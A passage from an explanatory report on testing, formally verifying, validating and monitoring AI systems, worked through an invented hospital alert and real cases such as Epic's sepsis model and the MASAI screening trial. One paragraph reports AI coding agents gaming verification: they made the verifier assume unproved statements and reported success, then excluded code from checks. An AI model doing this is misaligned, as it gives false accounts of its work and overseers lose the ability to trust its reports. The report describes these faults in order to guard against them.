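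Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common answer has probability at least $p_A$, and every other answer has probability at most $p_B$. The majority answer then stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two possible answers, alert or no alert, this simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The formula works because a small shift in the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a large majority cannot vanish at once.

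The hospital can't know $p_A$ exactly, so it estimates it by sampling. Suppose it uses noise of 0.1 and all 299 noisy copies of a patient's readings lead to an alert. By the zero-failure formula used for R2, $p_A$ is at least 99% with 95% confidence, so the radius is $0.1\times2.33$, or 0.233. The radius is a straight-line distance, so errors of 0.1 in two readings add up to a distance of 0.141, which is inside it, while errors of 0.1 in six readings add up to 0.245, which is outside. If the hospital samples 2,995 copies and all of them lead to an alert, the radius grows to 0.309, which is large enough to cover the errors in all six readings.

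Unlike a proof, this guarantee has a 5% chance of failing for each patient because of unlucky sampling, so up to about 50 of 1,000 certificates could be unjustified. More copies or a stricter confidence level would reduce that number. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not the original model, so the hospital would have to run the model thousands of times per patient in real use. The noise makes the model less accurate. The radius protects the decision to alert, whereas R3 limits the score itself.

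### What engineers can prove about a system with a large model

Engineers can prove useful properties of a system without proving anything about the large model inside it. They assume the model might output anything, then prove that the surrounding code behaves acceptably whatever it receives.

For example, an engineer could prove for R2 that every score goes to the chart of the patient whose readings produced it, even if the model returns nonsense. For part of R4, the hospital can use the second score described earlier, which depends only on vital signs. If the code raises an alert whenever either score crosses the threshold, an engineer can prove that no text in the notes can suppress an alert that the vital signs alone would trigger. This proof does not cover patients whose danger shows only in the notes.

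Permissions work similarly. If the alert has no access to the prescribing system, a proof about the access-control code covers every instruction that an attacker might plant. AI agents that need broad access are harder to restrict. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, proposes that an agent first submit its plan and that an automatic solver check it against formal business rules before allowing any action. This prevents only what the rules forbid, so an agent with permission to email patients could still send them bad advice.

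Output filters are easy to verify if they look for something exact, such as a patient number in a message to an outside address, but filters that classify text by meaning usually contain a learned model. The sentence filters in the verification competition are small networks that sort sentences for chatbots, including medical ones. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which represent a point. Researchers then reword the sentence in several ways, draw a box around the resulting points, and use the verifier to check whether the filter classifies everything in the box correctly. The filter did so in 418 of 1,080 cases. A proof covers only the box, and another rewording of the same sentence could fall outside it.

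### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few organisations could afford proofs about the code surrounding their AI models. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mainly to the cost of writing proofs by hand. During 2026, AI systems took over much of this work. They write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks every step.

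De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how in early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct. In October, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) and cover the compiled code, which is what a computer runs. A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled code if the compiler introduces an error.

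Writing proofs can also expose faults in existing software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases with almost no human labour. The workflow found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the effort involved. AI agents wrote encryption and secure-messaging software, and a verifier proved all 49,280 required statements. For one encryption component, supervising the agents took about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

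"Verified" meant different things for different parts of that software. For some of the encryption code, the proofs show that it calculates the right result. For the communication protocols, they show only that the program never makes errors such as reading outside its own memory. A buyer should therefore ask which properties the supplier has proved.

Large projects were still difficult in mid-2026. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects to write and prove correct, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects. Newer models have since overtaken those tested.

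AI agents sometimes cheat at verification. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some statements, it made the verifier assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from verification. Ye and colleagues addressed the same risk by restoring the original specifications before marking proofs, and by rejecting any that relied on new assumptions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) also advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting it.

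The checker can also have faults. In August 2026, AI agents found bugs in Lean's kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes the response, which includes a new kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close expert supervision. Users can now check a proof with several independent kernels, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

A verified program can still fail because of errors in code that its proofs don't cover. The experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) used Claude to run the verified zlib more than 105 million times on malformed inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a serious one in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. It also found a crash in the code that reads archive files, a part of the program that nobody had proved anything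 about.

These methods could save the hospital some testing when the supplier changes the software around the model. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that rewrite a program to make it faster and prove the new version equivalent to the old one. With such a proof, the hospital would not have to restart its count of clean records for R2, as long as it also checked for effects the proof does not cover, such as timing.

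### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to prove the safety of an AI system's effects on the world as well as its code. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification within that world model. The certificate can be a bound on the probability of harm.

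Supporters of verification argue that testing cannot cover everything a very capable system might do, especially if the system can recognise a test. A proof avoids this problem because a simple program can check it, even if the AI that wrote it is untrustworthy.

Critics accept the logic but doubt that anyone can write the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof about a model gives strong guarantees about the world only if the model is detailed and accurate, and that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model that way. To prove that no patient on the hospital's wards will deteriorate unattended, an engineer would need equations for human physiology and for what nurses do. Supporters reply that an incomplete model can still be useful, because it can allow for wide uncertainty and the system can switch to a safe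 fallback when observations contradict the model.

Sasaki (2026) covers a separate competition in which tools verify a network together with the machine it controls. The network competition also includes a task on the stability of a drone's controller, where the winner solved all 80 checks and produced 68 proofs. But those proofs use a small network that approximates the drone's flight in two dimensions, so they don't cover three-dimensional flight or wind.

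Recent progress in AI-written proofs weakens one objection to the programme, that proofs take too much work. It does much less to answer Dickson, because hospital wards, unlike programs, have no exact definition. For now the approach looks most promising for things that people design and can describe precisely, such as chips, access controls and some machines.

### Errors in the specification

The hardest errors to eliminate are in the specification itself, because a correct proof shows only that the system matches its specification, even if the specification is wrong. In one of Philipp's encryption components, a routine handled messages correctly for the smallest setting but not for the larger ones. All the proofs succeeded, and the published test cases for the smallest setting passed. Only the test cases for the larger settings revealed the fault.

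In another component, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys. Again every proof succeeded, because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The connection appeared to work until the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used independent program. Philipp concludes that teams need proofs, standard test cases, trials with independent software and human review, because each catches different faults.

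A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. The main theorem about the verified zlib is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that never compressed anything would also satisfy this theorem. R3 and the metamorphic tests have the same weakness, because a model that gave every patient the same score would pass both. The hospital needs R1 to rule out such a model. Engineers can look for these gaps by deliberately adding faults to a copy of the system and checking whether the proof fails.

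Sometimes no system could meet the specification. The hospital might require every alert to reach a nurse within one minute, and also require a doctor to approve every alert first. A system could follow either rule alone, but not both while the only doctor is in surgery. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that several specifications contradicted one another. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed.

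Machines can find contradictions in a specification, but people still have to compare it with its purpose. A clinician who has never seen the code may be the best reviewer, because an engineer who wrote both the specification and the program can easily make the same mistake in each. Whether 0.08 is a sensible limit for R3 depends on the patients and nurses it will affect.

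## Validation: checking that a system suits its actual use

The hospital's alert could meet all four requirements and still help nobody. R1 measures how many patients the alert finds, but not how many of them a nurse was already treating. If the alert fires mainly for patients staff are already worried about, it can pass R1 without changing their care. A widely used American product had much the same problem.

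### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical records software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of which involved sepsis.

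Epic had reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

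The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic trained its model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The model would have passed a check against Epic's own definition, but hospitals needed a warning about patients whose sepsis clinicians had not yet recognised.

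The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, which measured how the timing of predictions affected the model's accuracy. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted every prediction from a hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because predicting further ahead is harder for any model, but a score of 53% is nearly useless at the stage when a warning would help most.

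Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when the study excluded predictions made after clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

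The new version is clearly better, but the study left out two groups of patients. The consensus definition, as the study applied it, counts a patient only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it misses anyone whose sepsis went untreated. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. At an alert threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases, the model therefore detects about 42% of the total.

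### R1 on a new ward

Even with the right target, a system can fail when it moves to a new place. In the invented test, the alert found 86% of the patients who deteriorated. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the share of other patients wrongly flagged and $\pi$ the share of patients who deteriorate, then the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

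The hospital now considers two more wards, one with sicker patients and one for planned surgery. For every 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Patients who deteriorate | Found | False alarms | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward with sicker patients | 100 | 86 | 90 | 49% |
| Original wards | 50 | 43 | 95 | 31% |
| Planned-surgery ward | 20 | 17 | 98 | 15% |
| Planned-surgery ward, retrained model | 20 | 17 | 49 | 26% |

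R1 requires at least 20% of alerts to be correct, so the alert fails R1 on the planned-surgery ward even though the model is the same. With these error rates, the alert fails R1 wherever fewer than about 2.8% of patients deteriorate. The hospital could add that limit to the operating conditions, with some margin for the uncertainty in its estimates.

The last row assumes that the supplier retrains the model and cuts the false flags to 5% while recall stays at 86%. The hospital has to check the recall, because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the alert less sensitive. Collecting new evidence for the retrained model is slow, because finding 200 deteriorating patients on this ward takes about 10,000 records.

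On real wards, $r$ and $f$ change as well as $\pi$. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system so that Epic's new model found 60% of the sepsis cases in the study. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of visits, compared with 4.1% at Michigan. If nothing else differed, the formula would predict a smaller share of correct alerts at MetroHealth, but 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 13% at Michigan. The model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 17% at Michigan, which treats more complicated illnesses.

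The threshold that gave 60% recall also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. A hospital therefore needs results from its own wards as well as the local rate of deterioration.

### Choosing a method

Teams usually begin with methods that are cheap and put nobody at risk. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, describes a typical sequence for medicine: tests on stored data, tests at other sites, silent running, early clinical use and then a randomized trial. Expert review and simulation can come before or alongside these. The costs below are rough estimates for a system like the hospital alert.

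| | Main cost | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A few days of clinicians' time | That the target, inputs or timing are wrong for the job | How often the system fails |
| Data from another site | Weeks or months, and access to records | Whether performance holds for other patients and equipment | Whether live data arrive in time |
| Simulation | Weeks or months, including validating the simulator | How the system and staff respond to rare or dangerous events | Anything missing from the simulator |
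| Silent running | Months, and a live data connection | Whether the system works on current patients | What staff do with the output |
| Supervised pilot | Staff who check every output, and some risk to patients | How people use the system, and what it does to their work | Whether patients do better than they would have without it |
| Randomized trial | Years, and often thousands of patients | Whether using the system changes outcomes | Other settings and later versions |

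Expert review can find faults that testing on a large dataset would miss. Wong and colleagues note that Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input. A nurse reading the list of inputs could have pointed out that once a doctor orders antibiotics, the warning is late.

External validation means testing a system on data from elsewhere, and one good result is not enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a buyer could have found a published result to support either buying or rejecting it. The College of Policing tells British police forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had.

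### Simulation and the validity of the simulator

Simulation lets a team create events that would be dangerous or rare in reality. The hospital could model a night when six patients deteriorate within an hour and see how long each waits for a nurse. It could also ask real nurses to respond to the alert in a training room with mannequins, which would show more about their behaviour but take more time per case.

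A simulator is itself a system with an intended use, so the team has to validate it as well. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested a simulated golf cart, for example, the simulator handled only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so it fell steadily further behind. It was also too slow to process the laser scanner's full view, so the engineers kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. They judged that the narrower view did not affect the cases they were testing, but those tests can't support any claim about obstacles further to the side.

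The timing also varied between runs, so if engineers changed the cart's software and a repeated test gave a different result, they could not be sure the change had caused it. More realistic equipment does not automatically make a test more valid, and the laboratory rig had its own distortions. The engineers had scaled down the distances to fit the room, and the cart's sensors measured distance much less consistently at close range.

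To validate a simulator, the team compares its predictions with real measurements that were not used to build it. The comparison should cover the quantity the decision depends on, under the conditions that matter. Suppose the hospital's ward model predicts that nurses reach a patient six minutes after an alert at night, but in 40 staged drills they take 14 minutes on average. The model would then be unsuitable for decisions about night alerts, even if its daytime predictions were accurate. If the team adjusts the simulator to fit the drills, it needs new drills to check the adjusted version.

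### Silent running

In a silent trial, the system runs on live data but staff do not see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts a blocked kidney in infants. The model's AUC was 0.90 during development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The researchers found shifts in the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

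Silent running also tests the model's connections to the hospital's other systems. The hospital would record how often readings are missing, how late the notes arrive and how often the alert runs on a patient outside its operating conditions. It should lock the model before the silent run starts, as the College of Policing advises for live trials, because the run won't give a clear result if the model changes partway through.

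The main drawback of a silent trial is how long it takes. If the planned-surgery ward admits 500 patients a month and 2% deteriorate, the hospital will wait 20 months to see 200 deteriorations. The hospital also has to decide in advance what researchers should do if they notice a silent alert for a patient whom nobody is checking. Ignoring the alert may be indefensible, but each time researchers intervene, the system affects care, which a silent trial is meant to prevent.

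Results from silent trials are easier to interpret than results from live use. Once nurses act on alerts, they may prevent the deteriorations the system predicted, and a correct alert then looks like a false alarm in the records. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS tool that ran silently first, and the results were used in its safety documents. There is still little agreement on how to run such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a review that found huge variation in their methods and measures.

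### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, who can go blind from a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could detect the condition with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

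For Beede, Baylor and colleagues' *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using the tool. MIT Technology Review's account, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, describes what they found. Google had designed the model to reject poor images, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet caused further delays, and at one clinic staff could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

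An accuracy test would not have shown any of this, but the pilot did. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on a tool used to screen 7,651 patients at nine sites in Thailand's screening programme. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and their readings also served as a comparison. The tool found 91.4% of patients whose sight was at risk and the specialists found 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. But the study had no group of clinics without the tool, so it could not show whether the tool saved anyone's sight.

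### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can answer that kind of question because it assigns people to the new system by chance. The MASAI trial in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

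Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval is below that limit, so the result shows that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. It does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

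Other results favoured AI more clearly. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's earlier analyses, in which detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Experts disagree about whether finding the extra cancers is a real benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, notes that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. Some caution is warranted because AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000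 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have surfaced more than two years later, or never, and the trial can't show which. The benefit may still be large, since the purpose of screening is to find dangerous cancers years early.

Researchers usually test a ward alert by randomizing whole wards, because a nurse can't easily use the alert for one patient and not for the next. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a trial of this kind, which tested CONCERN, a system that warns of patient deterioration, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

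Comparing CONCERN with Epic's first model also shows that the same kind of input can be useless or valuable depending on who receives the alert. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN looks at how often and when nurses check a patient, so it relies on clinicians' suspicions, as Epic's model did. But CONCERN passes the nurses' concern on to the whole care team, some of whom may not have noticed anything.

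Trials like these need many participants and can take years. Even if the hospital could randomize individual patients, it would need about 9,800 in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a drop in mortality from 0.95% to 0.55%. Randomizing whole wards would require more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. MASAI enrolled its first participants in 2021 and published its final results in 2026. In that time, a supplier may replace its model several times.

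### People in the loop

MASAI shows that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, but not whether AI alone would have done better still, because the trial had no AI-only group. Sánchez describes a trial that did have one, in which doctors diagnosed written cases. The doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model and written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, but the result shows that a person with a good system can do worse than the system alone.

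Whether a system helps the people using it depends on what they do with its output. Suppose that nurses on ordinary rounds reach 70% of deteriorating patients in time, and that an alert has a fixed recall of 86%, meaning it flags 86% of those patients. If the nurses answer every alert and their rounds still find 70% of the patients it misses, they reach 96% in total. If they come to rely on the alert, so that their rounds find only 20% of the patients it misses, they reach 89%. If they keep up their rounds but ignore half the alerts, they reach 83%. If they ignore half the alerts and their rounds also find only 20% of the remaining patients, they reach 54%, which is worse than having no alert.

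There is some evidence for both problems. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and that wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. In one study, doctors' success at finding polyps without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Sánchez treats these results as early signals, because the studies were small or had weak designs. A before-and-after comparison can also reflect a change in the patients.

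Epic's first sepsis model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals switched it off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026). Wong and colleagues report that staff using the improved version still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurs within the next 12 hours. A hospital can reduce the total by suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient, but the remaining alerts are no more likely to be correct.

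During its pilot, the hospital should measure how many alerts lead to a bedside check, how long nurses take to arrive, and how often they check patients who have no alert. The last figure would reveal over-reliance before it harmed many patients. The hospital can test whether nurses notice wrong scores by showing them some in the training room, where no real patient is at risk.

### Who defines the need

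Validating a system requires first deciding what it is for. *AI as an intervention* recommends starting from the outcome that should improve for patients and working backwards to what the model should predict. For the hospital, that outcome might be fewer deaths or fewer emergency transfers to intensive care, and the best alert for one may not be best for the other.

ISO/IEC describes validation as checking the "implied and explicit needs of end-users and organizations". On the wards, the end-users are nurses and the organisation is the hospital. Patients are neither, although they bear most of the risk, so a hospital that followed this wording literally could validate the alert without talking to any of them.

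Patients and staff may well want different things. The chief nurse counts a false alarm as ten minutes of work, but to a patient it may mean waking at three in the morning for a needless check. A patient who speaks little English may have shorter notes, which give the model less information. The hospital is more likely to hear about such problems if it asks former patients, relatives and night staff, including agency nurses, before it sets the target and thresholds.

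Consultation can continue during testing. For public-facing tools such as chatbots, the College of Policing suggests telling members of the public that the tool is still on trial, then inviting them to try it and give feedback. *The silent trial* reports that patients did not know enough about how the model would affect their care, and the researchers used that finding when they designed the screens.

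The people consulted about a system may disagree about what it should do. For example, patients may want fewer night-time checks while doctors want earlier warnings, and the hospital cannot determine the right balance from data alone. It should name the person who decides, and record the objections and the reasons for overruling them, so that it can revisit the decision if those objections turn out to be right.

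## Monitoring a system in use

Six months after launch, the hospital's alert may be scoring a different mix of patients, using readings from newer monitors, and running on software that the supplier has updated twice. The hospital monitors the alert to check whether the earlier evidence about it still applies.

There are few established practices for monitoring AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. The experts consulted agreed that AI systems need monitoring after release, but reported a lack of validated methods. Some participants said it was often unclear what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Because the study collects opinions, it shows which obstacles practitioners notice but not how much harm each one causes.

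### What to watch

The hospital can watch six things. The delays below are rough estimates for the alert.

| | Signal | Usual delay | Main objective served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing readings, patients' ages, length of notes | Minutes to days | Robustness |
| Outputs | Number of alerts, spread of risk scores | Hours to a week | Reliability |
| Outcomes | Share of deteriorating patients that the alert found | Weeks | Performance |
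| Surrounding software | Lost results, outages, unusual logins | Seconds to hours | Reliability and security |
| User complaints | Nurses' reports of odd or useless alerts | Days to weeks | Performance and reliability |
| Incidents | Harm to a patient, a near miss or an attack | Days to months | All four |

Early signals are usually the weakest evidence of harm. A missing reading shows up within minutes but may not matter. After a preventable death, reviewers may need weeks to work out whether the alert contributed.

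The signals are also recorded in different places. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs as an obstacle, and the hospital's bedside monitors, records software and model may each keep their own log. The hospital should therefore give every set of readings an identifier that stays with it all the way to the nurse's screen, and record which version of the model scored it.

### Drift

To detect drift in the inputs, the hospital compares recent patients with those in its tests. One common measure, the population stability index, divides a variable into bands. If $e_i$ is the share of test patients in band $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of recent patients, the index is

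$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Suppose 30% of the test patients were under 50, 40% were between 50 and 69, and 30% were older. If the shares are now 20%, 35% and 45%, the index is 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. Neither cut-off shows whether the alert has become worse, since it may work just as well on older patients.

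Testing many inputs also produces false alarms. If the hospital tests 40 inputs every week at the 5% level, it will get about two alarms a week when nothing has changed. Checking inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Engineers can look for such changes by training a second model to tell recent records from old ones. If that model does better than chance on records it has not seen, the newer data differ from the older data.

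None of these methods reliably detects drift in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Suppose surgeons start prescribing a drug that slows the heart. A patient who is bleeding internally may then lack the fast pulse that the model learned to treat as a warning. The hospital may notice that pulses are slower on average, but it needs data on patients' outcomes to detect that a normal pulse is now weaker evidence against internal bleeding.

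Some changes to a system in use come from its supplier. The British government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, tells teams to retest a model whenever the model, its data or its software pipeline changes. It also calls for version control, because a team that doesn't know which version was running cannot reproduce a fault.

### Unfamiliar inputs

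Drift detection compares groups of patients, but the hospital also needs to know whether the alert is reliable for each patient. A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks each record before anyone relies on the alert's score.

Range checks are the simplest detectors of unusual inputs, and can catch a body temperature of 370 degrees. Other detectors measure how far a record lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. They can catch a slow pulse combined with very fast breathing, even if each reading is common by itself. The model's confidence is a poor substitute, because a neural network can give an extreme score to an input unlike anything it was trained on. Engineers can also train several models and flag patients for whom they give different predictions, though models trained on the same records may share mistakes.

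Suppose 5 of every 1,000 patients fall outside the alert's operating conditions. A detector that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 14 flags, about 10 of them false. That many false flags may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a quick manual check.

The hospital can test the detector on records from children or intensive care, which its operating conditions exclude. A detector that passes may still miss a new brand of monitor, and it offers little protection against planted text, which an attacker can write in the style of an ordinary note.

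### Runtime safeguards

A runtime safeguard acts on a case immediately by blocking an output or switching to a fallback. For example, if too many of a patient's readings are missing, the safeguard can replace the score with "no score, readings missing" and add the patient to a list for manual checks. If the language model that reads the notes stops responding, the system can switch to a score based on vital signs alone.

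Total failure of the alert can be hard to notice, because staff also see no alerts when no patient is deteriorating. Engineers therefore have the system send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a separate program that raises an alarm when the signal stops. The nurse's screen should also show when the system last scored each patient.

The fallback needs enough capacity. If safeguards hand over 50 patients a week and each manual check takes ten minutes, nurses will spend about eight hours a week on the checks. A network failure that hands over every patient on the same night would need a different plan, such as calling in extra staff.

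A human fallback can also make the wrong decision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, and NTSB's account is preliminary.

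Waiting longer would have delayed the car by a few seconds. When caution has such a small downside, a designer can require stronger evidence for overriding a safeguard than for leaving it in place. For example, a nurse on the wards might have to visit the patient before dismissing a warning.

### A control chart for the retrained alert

Suppose a group of hospitals now uses the retrained alert on its planned-surgery wards, which together admit 1,000 patients a week. As before, the figures are invented. Each week, 20 of these patients (2%) deteriorate. The alert finds 86% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which makes about 17 correct alerts and 49 false ones, or 66 in total.

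A control chart plots the weekly count between limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses. If patients trigger alerts independently, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average count. The usual limits lie three standard deviations from the average:

$$66\pm3\sqrt{66},$$

or about 42 and 90. A working alert will produce a count outside them in roughly 3 weeks out of 1,000.

The chart is good at catching large faults. If a fault in the monitors doubles the share of patients wrongly flagged, the count rises to about 115. If half the wards lose their connection, it falls to about 33. The chart will almost certainly signal either fault within a week.

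If the alert starts finding only 70% of deteriorating patients, it will find 14 a week instead of 17, and the average number of alerts will fall by about 3, to 63 a week. The chart will still signal in only about 3 weeks out of 1,000, the same as before. A full year within the limits is therefore no evidence that the alert still finds as many deteriorating patients as it used to.

To detect the fall, the hospitals need to check outcomes. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 86% to 70%, with a one-sided 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about

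$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.86\times0.14}+0.84\sqrt{0.70\times0.30}}{0.86-0.70}\right)^2\approx36$$

deteriorating patients, which is nearly two weeks' worth. In practice, they could raise an alarm if the alert missed nine or more of the last 36, when it should miss about five.

Waiting to learn outcomes delays detection further. If reviewers take three weeks to confirm who deteriorated, the hospitals will detect the problem after about five weeks. By then, around 100 patients will have deteriorated, and the alert will have missed 30 of them instead of 14.

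A hospital group that runs this check every two weeks should expect one or two false alarms a year. A three-sigma limit would nearly eliminate them, but it would need about 80 patients, or four weeks' worth. Smaller drops take longer to detect. At the original 5% level, detecting a drop from 86% to 80% would need about 230 patients, or more than eleven weeks' worth.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can shorten the wait because it updates after every patient. To detect the drop in recall to 70%, the chart adds 0.76 to a running total for each missed patient and subtracts 0.21 for each one found, but the total never goes below zero. The total stays near zero while the alert works properly. If recall falls to 70%, the total rises by about 1.7 a week on average until it reaches a limit the team has set.

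### When the alert prevents the outcome

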